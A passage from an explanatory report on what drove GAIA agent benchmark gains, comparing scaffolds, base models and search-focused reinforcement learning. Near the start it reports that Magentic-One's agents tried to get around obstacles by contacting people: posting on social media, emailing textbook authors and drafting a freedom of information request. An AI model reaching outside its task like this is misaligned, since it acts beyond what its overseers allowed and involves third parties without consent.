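The agent could recover from this mistake because a table without cities is visibly incomplete. An error in naming the easternmost city would be harder to notice. John Adams was born in a part of Braintree, Massachusetts, that now belongs to the city of Quincy, so two reliable pages may give different names, and GAIA's grading program accepts only the one in the answer key. The error would not show up in the Orchestrator's progress ledger, since every step would appear to have succeeded.

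Fourney and colleagues also found in Magentic-One's logs that when they removed some of its agents, the remaining ones sometimes worked around the loss. One task seemed to require running a program, but the team had no Coder or ComputerTerminal. FileSurfer read the code and worked out what it would print, and the team solved the task. In another case, the team had no FileSurfer to read a PDF, so it looked for a PDF viewer on the web.

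In a handful of runs across several tests, Magentic-One's agents made unwelcome attempts to get past an obstacle by recruiting people to help. They tried to post on social media and email textbook authors, and in one case they drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them.

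Magentic-One scored 32.3% on the GAIA test set when all its model-based agents used GPT-4o. It scored 38.0% when the Coder instead used o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model, and the Orchestrator used it for planning.

Fourney and colleagues measured what the ledgers contributed by replacing the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next. Performance on the validation set fell by 31%. Removing individual agents reduced it by 21% to 39%, with FileSurfer's removal causing the largest drop. These figures are almost certainly percentages of the original score rather than percentage points, because the same GPT-4o version scored only 32% on the test set.

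The experiment suggests that the ledgers help as a group, but it doesn't show which part of them mattered, because the simpler Orchestrator also had no plan, no check for repetition and no way to give other agents explicit instructions. The effect of removing an agent is also hard to interpret. The other agents sometimes found another way to do its job, so the drop measures what the agent added beyond those workarounds.

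### Actions written as code

In most early scaffolds, the model requested a tool by writing a short request in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. To search for the clinical trial in GAIA's Level 1 example, it might write `{"tool": "search", "query": "h pylori acne"}`. The scaffold then ran the search and returned the results. Each request normally covered one action, so looking up the longitudes of 40 cities took 40 requests.

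The alternative is to let the model write a short program in which each tool is a function. For the question about presidents' birthplaces, a single action could look up every city and pick out the two extremes:

```python
longitudes = {}
for city in birthplaces:
    longitudes[city] = find_longitude(city)
print(min(longitudes, key=longitudes.get))
print(max(longitudes, key=longitudes.get))
```

Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes an agent built this way in about 24 hours, the day after OpenAI released Deep Research. The agent, called Open Deep Research, used a simple text-only browser and a file reader from Magentic-One and scored 55.2% on the validation set. When the developers switched the same setup to JSON, the score fell to 33%, a loss of about 37 questions.

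That is one of the largest effects reported for a single design choice on GAIA. The post cites earlier research in which writing actions as code reduced the number of steps by about 30%, which leaves fewer chances for error. A program can also store an image or a table under a name and reuse it several steps later. Models have seen a lot of code in training, so they may be better at writing it than at filling in forms.

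The effect may be larger or smaller in other systems, because Hugging Face reported only one comparison with one scaffold. The JSON version may also have received less attention than the version the team was trying to improve. Open Deep Research scored about nine points more than Magentic-One on the validation set, a difference Hugging Face attributed mostly to the use of code. That comparison is weaker evidence than the one with JSON because the two systems also differed in other ways.

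### Omne's router and Manus

Omne, which led the leaderboard in October 2024, first uses a router built on o1-preview to decide whether a question needs the web. If the question and its attached file contain all the information needed, the router sends them to a "logic expert", also built on o1-preview, which can use a file reader. Otherwise, the router sends the question to a team of agents built on GPT-4o with four tools: a browser, Bing search, the file reader and the logic expert.

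Routing is meant to use each model where it is strongest. Some GAIA questions, such as the one about a Rubik's cube, are self-contained puzzles, and web searches would only distract the model. If a question does need a fact from the web, the router may mistakenly send it to a model that can't look anything up.

*Long Term Memory* gives no score for Omne without its router, so the gain from routing is unknown. Magentic-One is a rough comparison because it used the same two models at about the same time but had no such router. Omne scored 40.5% on the test set and Magentic-One 38.0%, a difference of about eight questions, which Fourney and colleagues found was not statistically significant. *Long Term Memory* also gives no GAIA score for Omne without long-term memory, the feature it mainly argues for.

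The scaffold's contribution is even harder to separate from the models' in Manus, a commercial agent built on other companies' models, because its scores apply to the whole product. *AgentOrchestra* lists Manus's validation scores as 86.5% at Level 1, 70.1% at Level 2 and 57.7% at Level 3, which average about 73% when weighted by the number of questions. The 86.5% that Steel.dev's tracker gives for Manus as a whole therefore appears to be its Level 1 score.

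### One agent or several

Many of the leading entries of 2024 used teams of agents, and Fourney and colleagues believed this design was one of the main reasons for Magentic-One's performance. In a team, each agent has fewer tools to choose from, and a long web page in one agent's context doesn't crowd out the plan in another's. But agents have to pass information to each other, and details can get lost.

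*JoyAgent-JDGenie* compared a single agent with teams of agents. The single agent followed the ReAct pattern, had every tool except the browser and could take more steps than usual. The teams combined a planning agent with specialists. Scores are percentages on the validation set.

| JoyAgent version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 84.9 | 75.6 | 30.8 | 71.5 |
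| Planning and search agents | 80.6 | 74.4 | 33.5 | 69.9 |
| Planning, search and logic agents | 81.1 | 74.4 | 34.6 | 70.3 |
| Team with browser, first arrangement | 56.6 | 58.1 | 26.9 | 52.7 |
| Team with browser, second arrangement | 60.3 | 65.1 | 34.3 | 58.8 |
| Single agent and three-agent team combined | 86.6 | 77.9 | 42.3 | 75.2 |

The single agent did better than every team, which surprised the developers. It led the teams without a browser by less than two points, and the two teams with one by about 13 and 19 points. At Level 3, the single agent answered eight of the 26 questions correctly and the three-agent team answered nine, a difference too small to support the developers' conclusion that teams without a browser improved performance significantly at that level.

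JoyAgent's best version ran both the single agent and the three-agent team, then had another model compare their work and write the final answer. Its pass@1 score of 75.2% therefore counts two separate attempts at each question as one. The extra attempt may explain much of the gain.

Hu and colleagues, also at JD.com, found a clearer benefit from teams of agents. Their single agent scored 36.2% on GAIA, and their team scored 42.2%. Most of the improvement was at Levels 2 and 3. The percentages match the size of the test set, which suggests that the team answered 12 of the 49 Level 3 questions correctly, compared with five for the single agent. At Level 1, the team answered one more of the 93 questions correctly than the single agent did.

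This fits Fourney and colleagues' suggestion that coordination adds a fixed amount of extra work, which is worthwhile on long tasks but creates more chances for error on short ones. The two JD.com results could also differ because one single agent scored 36% and the other 71%, which left a team much more room to improve on the first.

*Mem²Evolve* (2026) describes an agent that can create both new tools and new expert agents as it works. It scored 76.3% on GAIA, 75.3% when it couldn't create expert agents, and 21.7% when it couldn't create tools. The last score is so low probably because the agent had few other useful tools.

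### Checking each step

Another way to improve a scaffold is to have it check each result before moving on. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* describes how Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst, does this on GAIA. Its agents return each result in fixed fields: a value, a source, a confidence flag and the type of error, if any. A planner compares these with the original question and can change the plan before the next step. It changed the plan on about 38% of tasks, mostly because a source had failed.

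The paper also gives a formula for how much checking can help. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*. The check catches a share *c* of the errors and repairs a share *r* of those it catches. It also wrongly flags a share *f* of the correct steps and damages a share *b* of those it flags. The probability of getting a step right after the check is:

*p′* = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

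The first term covers correct steps that pass the check, and the second covers errors that the check repairs. On a separate test with spreadsheets, Leni's checker caught eight of 40 faulty results and repaired six of the eight, with no false alarms. That gives a catch rate *c* of 0.20, a repair rate *r* of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.

If an agent got 90% of steps right, a checker with those rates would raise that to 91.5%, and the agent's chance of getting ten steps in a row right would rise from 35% to 41%. If the checker caught 80% of errors instead of 20%, that chance would be 66%. But a checker as weak as Leni's would do more harm than good if it damaged more than one correct step in 60. These figures are only illustrative, because Leni measured its rates on whole spreadsheet tasks, not on single steps of GAIA questions.

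Leni's own estimates for GAIA suggest that checking made little difference. A minimal scaffold scored about 60% on the validation set. Splitting the work between a planner and other agents raised this to about 70%, and choosing a suitable model for each step raised it to about 74%. Checking brought it to 75.2%. Only the last figure comes from regraded runs, so the gain of about one point from checking could be noise.

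Using a separate model as the checker may also help. On the spreadsheet test, Leni got six successful repairs with a small model trained for checking, but two when the model that had written the spreadsheet checked its own work. Leni ran this comparison only once and has not repeated it on GAIA.

### Which gains developers measured

The table below lists the comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of one design choice. Each row compares two versions of the same system by the percentage of GAIA questions they answered correctly. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the systems used different models and were tested on different sets of questions.

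| Design choice | Source | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research agent | *AgentOrchestra* | 36.5 | 57.1 |
| Browser agent | *AgentOrchestra* | 57.1 | 72.8 |
| Browser agent | *JoyAgent-JDGenie* | 70.3 | 52.7 or 58.8 |
| Agent for analysing files, images, audio and video | *AgentOrchestra* | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| Building new tools | *AgentOrchestra* | 79.1 | 89.0 |
| Building new tools | *Mem²Evolve* | 21.7 | 76.3 |
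| Actions written as code, not JSON | Hugging Face | 33 | 55.2 |
| Google search instead of Bing | *JoyAgent-JDGenie* | 58.8 | 75.2 |
| Team instead of a single agent | Hu and colleagues | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| Team instead of a single agent | *JoyAgent-JDGenie* | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Planning that adapts during the run | Hu and colleagues | 42.2 | 52.2 |
| Memory of earlier runs | Hu and colleagues | 52.2 | 59.1 |

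AgentOrchestra gives the most complete breakdown. It started with only a planning agent and added four specialist agents one at a time, which raised the test score from 36.5% to 89.0%. The web research and browsing agents together accounted for 109 of the 158 additional correct answers. The last of the four writes new tools when the existing ones fall short. It made more than 50 tools during the evaluation, and the system reused about 30% of them in later tasks. Adding this agent produced 30 more correct answers, ten of them at Level 3, where the score rose from 61.2% to 81.6%.

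The order in which developers add parts affects how much credit each one gets. A tool that analyses images is of little use until the agent can find the right image, so it would probably have raised the score less if AgentOrchestra's developers had added it before web search. The results from Hu and colleagues have the same problem. Adaptive planning added 29 right answers at Level 2 and memory added 14 at Level 1, but the split might have been different if they had added memory first.

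Removing one part at a time from a complete system avoids the problem that a part's measured value depends on the order in which parts are added, though it can hide the value of parts that do similar jobs. *ToolSelf* (2026) used this method with an agent that can change its own setup between stages of a task. Running on Qwen3-8B, a small model, the complete agent scored 35.2%. When it couldn't pass on what it had learned from one stage to the next, it scored 27.3%, answering 13 fewer questions correctly. It answered seven fewer correctly when it couldn't set intermediate goals. Removing its control over strategy, tools or context length lowered the total by one to three questions, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

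Other claims about scaffolds have less support. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* credits its combination of search, code and file tools with gains of 30–60% over a basic plan-and-execute agent, but gives no table of results for that comparison. Hugging Face expected a browser that processes pages as images to improve Open Deep Research, but had not yet tested one. Omne's developers attributed its Level 3 results to powerful base models, especially those with strong reasoning. They did not run the same scaffold with weaker models.

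## What better models contributed

Better base models account for a large part of the rise in GAIA scores, but no experiment gives a single figure for their share. In one recent scaffold, replacing a 2024 model with a 2026 model raised the score by 19 percentage points. Moving a model from one scaffold to another can raise or lower its score by nearly 30 points. Since early 2025, developers have also trained models specifically to search the web, and some of these models score well in a very simple scaffold.

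### Ten models in two scaffolds

Developers usually choose their own model and build their own scaffold, so two published GAIA scores tend to come from different models in different scaffolds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe HAL, a shared testing system that can run many models in the same scaffold. They looked at nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested at least four of their chosen models in one scaffold.

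HAL tested ten models on GAIA's 165 validation questions. It tested some of them at two reasoning settings, which control how much a model can write to itself before it acts, and counts each setting as a separate model, for a total of 14. For Anthropic's Claude models, "High" means up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI does not publish the limits for its models.

One of the two scaffolds was Open Deep Research, the Hugging Face agent that writes its actions as code. The other was HAL's Generalist Agent, which uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark. Both use smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents.

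The 23 runs scored between 19.4% and 64.8%. The table shows the nine models and settings that Kapoor and colleagues tested in both scaffolds, with costs from HAL's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*.

| Model and setting | Generalist Agent, % | Cost | Open Deep Research, % | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 64.2 | $122 | 35.8 | $114 |
| o4-mini Low | 58.2 | $73 | 47.9 | $81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4 | $131 | 37.0 | $415 |
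| o4-mini High | 54.5 | $59 | 55.8 | $185 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7 | $74 | 50.3 | $110 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4 | $5 | 28.5 | $13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7 | $8 | 19.4 | $19 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3 | $273 | 57.6 | $1,686 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3 | $5 | 24.9 | $11 |

The choice of model clearly affects the score. In the Open Deep Research scaffold, GPT-4.1 answered 83 questions correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 32. GPT-5 did best in that scaffold, with 62.8%, but Kapoor and colleagues didn't run it in any other.

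The ranking of models depends on the scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet High had the highest score in the table with the Generalist Agent scaffold, but answered 47 fewer questions correctly with Open Deep Research. Claude Opus 4 answered 45 more correctly with Open Deep Research than with the Generalist Agent. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same with both.

The better scaffold is hard to predict. On two other benchmarks, scaffolds designed for the task beat the Generalist Agent in 9 of 12 comparisons on one and 11 of 12 on the other. On GAIA, the Generalist Agent beat Open Deep Research in 6 of the 9 pairs, even though Hugging Face had built Open Deep Research for this kind of question.

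### How much depends on the fit between model and scaffold

An analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, can divide the differences in the table among their sources. It treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + remainder

The model effect is how far a model's average over both scaffolds lies from the overall average, and the scaffold effect is the same for a scaffold. The remainder shows how well a particular model and scaffold work together, along with any luck in that run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet High in the Generalist Agent, the sum is 42.8 + 7.2 + 3.1 + 11.1 = 64.2. Squaring each kind of effect and adding up the squares over all 18 scores gives its share of the total variation:

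| Source of variation | All nine pairs | Six Claude and OpenAI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 63% | 14% |
| Scaffold | 5% | 6% |
| Fit between the two, and luck | 31% | 80% |

The model's share is large in the first column mainly because the table includes three models that scored poorly in both scaffolds. Among the Claude and OpenAI models, you could predict little about an agent's score from its model alone. A different selection of models and scaffolds would change the shares. Two scaffolds from the same software library may also differ less than two that share no code.

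Luck probably explains little of the remainder. HAL ran each combination once, but repeated runs of the same agent rarely differ by anywhere near 45 questions.

Software faults could explain more of the differences in scores. In the Generalist Agent, Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% without extra reasoning and 64.8% with it. In the five other comparisons on GAIA, extra reasoning changed the score by only one to eight points, and lowered it in three. In Open Deep Research, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 28.5%, about half the score of the slightly older Opus 4. OpenAI's o3 scored 32.7% there, well below the smaller o4-mini, released the same month.

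These results are odd if they measure only how capable the models are. Kapoor and colleagues describe several ways a working model can fail inside a scaffold. For example, OpenAI removed a setting from its programming interface for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds until the researchers repaired them. The researchers also found that scaffolds can fail silently. In a sample from three other benchmarks, about 40% of failed tasks involved at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. They did not apply this log analysis to GAIA, so the cause of the odd scores remains unknown.

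Poor fit can therefore mean either that a model works badly with a scaffold's instructions or that the connection between the two is faulty. In either case, a low score in one scaffold is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* observes that the best agents mostly used Claude models and concludes that the choice of base model matters. HAL's results make that conclusion less certain, because Claude models produced both the highest scores and some of the lowest. Developers who chose Claude may also have spent more effort adapting their scaffolds to it.

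### What the runs cost

A full run cost between $4.97 and $1,686, or between 3 cents and $10 per question. The most expensive run, Claude Opus 4 in Open Deep Research, answered 95 questions correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet High in the Generalist Agent answered 106 for $122. Claude Opus 4 High in the same scaffold answered 107 for $666, one more correct answer for an additional $543.

The scaffold affects cost as well as accuracy because it controls how often the model runs and how much text the model receives each time. Claude Opus 4 cost six times as much in Open Deep Research as in the Generalist Agent. HAL marks five of the 23 runs as offering the best accuracy for their cost, and all five used the Generalist Agent.

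The lowest costs depend on the assumed price per token. HAL's page lists the DeepSeek V3 run at $4.97, but Kapoor and colleagues' paper lists it at $29.27. The page lets readers change the token prices, so the two figures probably assume different ones.

### A 2026 model in the same scaffold as older ones

As of January 2026, the newest models in HAL's GAIA results dated from August 2025. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison of four general-purpose models on the validation set. All four ran in the same scaffold, NIS-Agent, and two also ran in Open Deep Research.

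NIS-Agent extends Open Deep Research to correct what Zhang and colleagues call inertia bias, a model's tendency to stick with its own earlier choices. To measure it, they collected 245 sets of irrelevant search results, for which the right response was to search again. They showed each set to a model both as the result of its own search and as information from someone else. Nearly all the models were better at rejecting the results when they were presented as someone else's, by roughly 15% to 30%.

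NIS-Agent asks the model to judge search results without seeing the search history. Before the agent submits an answer, a separate check reviews each step of its reasoning. With GPT-4o, its GAIA score fell from 61.8% to 59.4% without the first feature and to 57.0% without the second.

| Model | Open Deep Research, % | NIS-Agent, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
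| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 81.2 |

The better scaffold added seven points for GPT-4o and eight or nine for GPT-4.1. Within NIS-Agent, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, added 19 points, or 32 questions. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) Only two of those 32 questions were at Level 1, where GPT-4o already scored 81%. The rest were 22 at Level 2 and eight at Level 3.

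This comparison is the clearest evidence here that a better model alone raises GAIA scores. Its main limitation is that the newer model may have seen more of the public answers in training. It also doesn't show how high a scaffold like this could score, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro isn't the strongest model of late 2026.

GPT-4.1 in Open Deep Research scored 59.4% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison but 50.3% in HAL, a difference of 15 questions. The two tests may have used different software versions, search services, settings or grading. The gap is about as large as the improvement from NIS-Agent, so a small difference between scaffolds is weak evidence that one is better unless the same team ran both under the same conditions.

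Similar caution applies to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose scores varied with the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues list it at 72.7% in their own scaffold and at 66.7% and 69.7% in two other groups' scaffolds. HAL's best result for the model was 64.2%, and its worst was 35.8%, in Open Deep Research. The other four scores lie within nine points of each other, so the Open Deep Research result looks like the exception.

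### How reinforcement learning teaches a model to search

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in existing text. Little of that text shows someone searching the web, reaching a dead end and trying something else. Until 2025, most agents on GAIA relied on the scaffold's instructions to make up for this.

Developers can also use **supervised fine-tuning**, in which they collect records of successful searches, often by stronger models, and train the model to predict each thought and action in them. This teaches it how to call tools and what a sensible search looks like. However, the model trains only on other models' searches, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

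**Reinforcement learning** lets the model practise. For search, a typical round works like this:

1. Developers choose a question with a short answer that a grader can check.
2. The model makes several full attempts, from the first search to the final answer, using real or simulated tools. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. The grader gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
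4. The training program compares each reward with the average for that question.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely, and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.
6. The updated model attempts more questions, and the process repeats.

If the model makes *G* attempts and attempt *i* gets reward *R*ᵢ, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on the **advantage**:

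*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_G)/*G*

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If six succeed, each success gets only +0.25 and each failure gets −0.75. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the strongest effect. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so training works best on questions that the model can answer only some of the time.

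The reward does not identify which steps helped. If a successful attempt contains five useful searches and three pointless ones, training makes all eight more likely. Over thousands of attempts, useful searches appear more often in the successful ones, so training reinforces them more overall. The model can still keep making pointless searches that do no harm.

This method suits questions like GAIA's because their short answers are easy to check automatically. Developers don't have to specify when to rephrase a query or leave a page, because the model can learn this from whether its attempts succeed.

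### OpenAI's deep research

The first prominent system trained this way was OpenAI's deep research, which runs on an early version of the o3 reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company created new browsing tasks to train it. Some had a definite answer, and others were open-ended with a list of marking criteria. Another model graded each attempt by reasoning about how well it matched the answer or met the criteria.

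Through this practice, the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files, run Python programs for calculations and combine information from many websites. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2 February 2025), adds that it learned to backtrack and respond to what it found. Tasks usually took five to 30 minutes.

Deep research scored 67.36% on GAIA at pass@1. The post compares this with the previous best result, which it links to but does not name in its table:

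| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.9 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 63.6 |
| Deep research, pass@1 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 47.6 | 67.4 |

Training for search immediately made deep research competitive with the best existing agents on GAIA, but its lead over them was only about six questions out of 165. Its scores on each difficulty level don't correspond to whole numbers of questions, so they are probably averages over several attempts.

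It is hard to tell how much the training contributed, because OpenAI did not report a GAIA score for the same model with the same tools before that training. The difference between OpenAI's 67.4% and HAL's 32.7% for o3 in Open Deep Research is a very unreliable estimate of the training's effect. HAL tested the version of o3 released in April 2025 in a different scaffold, and its result is one of the suspiciously low scores described above.

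### Why text-only scores need a separate record

Developers of open-weight search models have published more detail about their training, but many of them test on only part of GAIA. They use the 103 validation questions that a system can answer from text alone, leaving out those that depend on images, recordings or other material. This is convenient for models that can't process images. According to *ReThinker* (2026), the subset has this mix of levels:

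| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full validation set | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
| Text-only subset | 39 | 52 | 12 | 103 |
| Left out | 14 | 34 | 14 | 62 |

The subset leaves out more than half of the Level 3 questions but only about a quarter of those at Level 1. This makes the subset slightly easier, even for a system that handles images as well as text. If deep research had kept the same score at each level, its total would have risen from 67.4% to 68.5% with the subset's mix of levels.

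The 62 missing questions create a much larger uncertainty. A system that scores 82% on the subset has answered about 84 questions correctly. Its score on the full validation set could be anywhere from 51%, if it failed every missing question, to 89%, if it answered them all correctly. The subset results don't show where in that range the system would fall.

Some tables mix scores on the text-only subset with scores on the full set. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists Search-o1-32B, an agent built on an open-weight model, at 39.8% overall and at 53.8%, 34.6% and 16.7% on the three levels. The level scores match 21 of 39, 18 of 52 and 2 of 12 questions, which are the level sizes in the text-only subset. The same table includes deep research's 67.36% on the full set.

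*Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by reporting results on the 165 questions and the 103 questions separately. Zhang and colleagues mark each text-only score in their comparison.

Grading can differ too. Several groups replace GAIA's strict scoring program with a language model, which may accept differently worded answers that the program would reject. The effect on scores may be small, but it is another reason not to rank systems from different papers based on a difference of a point or two.

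### Tongyi DeepResearch

Tongyi DeepResearch is an open-weight search model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token, so it takes relatively little compute to run. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) describes a training process that relies on questions written by AI.

To create a question, their system collects connected facts from the web into a network. It picks out part of the network, writes a question about it and makes the question harder by replacing names and dates with vaguer descriptions. One example describes a mounted army unit through its commander, a mineral discovery, a commemorative coin and a war, without naming any of them. It then asks which regiment the unit swapped places with in a 1930s reorganisation. The answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment.

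Such a question, like those in GAIA, has a short answer that takes several searches to find. The model can't search for the unit's name until it works out which unit the question refers to.

The training had three main stages:

- **Mid-training** continued the base model's original training on large amounts of AI-generated text about planning, reasoning and choosing actions.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** used successful attempts by other open models. More than a fifth of these examples were longer than 32,000 tokens and had over ten tool calls.
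- **Reinforcement learning** gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

During reinforcement learning, the system kept replacing questions that had become too easy with ones the model could answer only some of the time. The model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question, so it learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. The developers also left out some failed attempts, such as those that ran out of space before giving an answer, because learning from all failures could make the training collapse.

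Real websites and search services are slow, costly and sometimes unavailable. If a search fails for technical reasons, the model may get a reward of 0 for a good decision. The developers therefore first tested their methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia. For the real web, they built a system that stored earlier results, retried failed requests and switched to backup services. They concluded that good data and stable tools mattered more than the exact learning algorithm.

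The agent's developers tested it with a basic ReAct loop because they expected elaborate scaffolds to become obsolete as models improved. The agent could search the web and Google Scholar, open pages, run Python and read files, with at most 128 tool calls per question. It averaged 70.9% on GAIA over three runs in September 2025.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* also lists scores for much larger general-purpose models in ReAct loops, including Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%), GLM 4.5 (66.0%) and DeepSeek V3.1 (63.1%). If the conditions were comparable, training for search let a small model match or beat larger ones.

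It is unclear which questions these scores cover. According to the report, the test used the full validation set of 166 questions, but Zhang and colleagues label the same 68.3% score, from an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, as text-only. Until this is resolved, the scores of 70.9% for Tongyi and 67.4% for deep research should not be taken to show that Tongyi did better.

The developers did not report GAIA scores after each stage, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown. They did compare versions limited to 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. The 64,000-token version received the highest reward on the training questions. The 32,000-token version learned to give shorter responses, apparently because long attempts reached the limit and received no reward. However, the comparison favoured the 64,000-token version because the developers had selected the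 questions using a model with the same limit.

### MiroThinker

MiroThinker is another open-weight family, from the company MiroMind. In *MiroThinker*, the MiroMind Team (2025) trained versions with 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's Qwen models. The team wrote training questions by following links between web pages, extracting facts that connected the pages, and making those facts less specific. For example, "Paris" might become "a European capital". They added questions from about a dozen public datasets, and had several existing models produce searches that answered them.

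MiroThinker's training began with supervised fine-tuning. The second stage, **direct preference optimisation**, used pairs of previously recorded attempts at the same question, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. It trained the model to make the successful attempt more likely relative to the failed one. The third stage was reinforcement learning with new attempts.

MiroThinker could take up to 600 turns on a question, far more than the 128 tool calls allowed for Tongyi. To make room for that many turns, the scaffold kept the model's thoughts and actions but removed all but the five most recent tool results. Otherwise, the agent was a simple ReAct loop.

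These are its scores on the text-only subset, averaged over eight runs and graded by GPT-4.1:

| Model | Text-only GAIA, % |
|---|---|
| MiroThinker, 8 billion parameters | 66.4 |
| MiroThinker, 30 billion | 73.5 |
| MiroThinker, 72 billion | 81.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 High | 76.4 |

The largest version scored 15.5 points more than the smallest with the same tools and a similar training process. This is good evidence that the model matters, though the versions started from two different generations of Qwen, so size may not be the only cause. The comparisons involving Claude and GPT-5 are weaker because those scores come from other organisations' reports.

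*MiroThinker* also compares the 30-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, with the earlier version having had only supervised fine-tuning. Across GAIA and three other benchmarks, the later version scored eight to ten points higher on average and used tools many more times per question. The developers concluded that performance improves with more interaction, much as it does with model size.

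The comparison shows that the additional training helped, but not that longer searches caused the improvement. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to search better as well as longer, and the second training stage may also have contributed to the gain. The developers acknowledged that some of the new tool calls were redundant, which is expected when the reward depends only on the final answer.

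Another reason to be cautious about the GAIA gain is that the developers tracked the model's accuracy on the same 103 questions during reinforcement learning. This doesn't mean they trained on the answers, but if they used those results to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, the final score would be somewhat too high.

The MiroMind Team (2026) changed its emphasis in its next report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, arguing that longer searches can accumulate errors and that the quality of each step matters more. The team added a mid-training stage focused on individual decisions, such as making a plan or summarising evidence. It also lowered the limit for GAIA to 200 turns, although an agent that ran out could restart from scratch up to five times.

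MiroThinker-1.7 scored 82.7% on GAIA, and a smaller version scored 80.3%. MiroThinker-H1 is MiroThinker-1.7 with two kinds of checking added. One prompts the agent to consider alternatives at individual steps, and the other examines the evidence for the final answer and can require more work. H1 scored 88.5%, nearly six points more than MiroThinker-1.7. Because the underlying model is the same, this gain comes from the program around it and the additional computation, not from better training.

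*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* appears to describe these as scores on all of GAIA, but it compares them with GPT-5's 76.4%, which the earlier report listed among text-only results. The improvement from 82.7% to 88.5% is meaningful if both scores cover the same questions. It is less certain that 88.5% can be compared with other systems' full validation scores.

### Training away a weakness that a scaffold can also fix

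Zhang and colleagues built NIS-Agent, which reduces inertia bias by hiding the search history from the model when it judges the results. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to resist the bias.

Each practice attempt in their reinforcement learning consisted of a single decision. The model received the results of its first search and had to rephrase the query, open a page or stop. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on choosing the right action, and one-tenth on using the correct format. The model therefore got feedback on the decision itself rather than on an answer many steps later.

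The trained model, NIS-8B, judged search results about equally well whether or not the search was its own. In the NIS-Agent scaffold, it scored 63.6% on the full validation set, against 61.8% for GPT-4o. A small model with the right training and a suitable scaffold can therefore match a much larger general-purpose model from 2024. The main results don't include Qwen3-8B before this training, so they don't show how many points the training added.

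This example also shows why the relative contributions of model and scaffold can shift over time. A scaffold may contain a planner, a checker or a rule about when to search again because current models do these jobs badly. If later training teaches the model to do them well, those features add less to the score.

### How much of the rise each explains

Researchers used GPT-4o in both 2024 and 2026, which allows a rough comparison of the two contributions. Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of agents from November 2024, scored 32.3% on the test set with GPT-4o. NIS-Agent scored 61.8% on the validation set with the same model, and 81.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

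By raw scores, the better scaffold added 29.5 points and the better model added 19.4. But Magentic-One was scored on the test set, and agents of its time often scored five to ten points higher on the validation set. If Magentic-One would have scored seven points higher on the validation set, the scaffold's contribution falls to about 22 points. The two contributions are then nearly equal in log-odds (0.9 for the scaffold and 1.0 for the model), which account for the different starting scores.

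This estimate could easily be wrong because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, the grading may have differed, and leaked answers may have helped the 2026 runs. It also depends on the order of the changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have gained more or less than 19 points over GPT-4o in Magentic-One, and HAL's results show that such differences between scaffolds can be large.

The estimate also starts in late 2024, after GPT-4o had replaced the GPT-4 used in GAIA's first tests. It leaves out the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and the effect of the basic tools that early scaffolds added. Even a very good model would fail many GAIA questions without web access, so part of the rise in scores depended on both the model and the scaffold.

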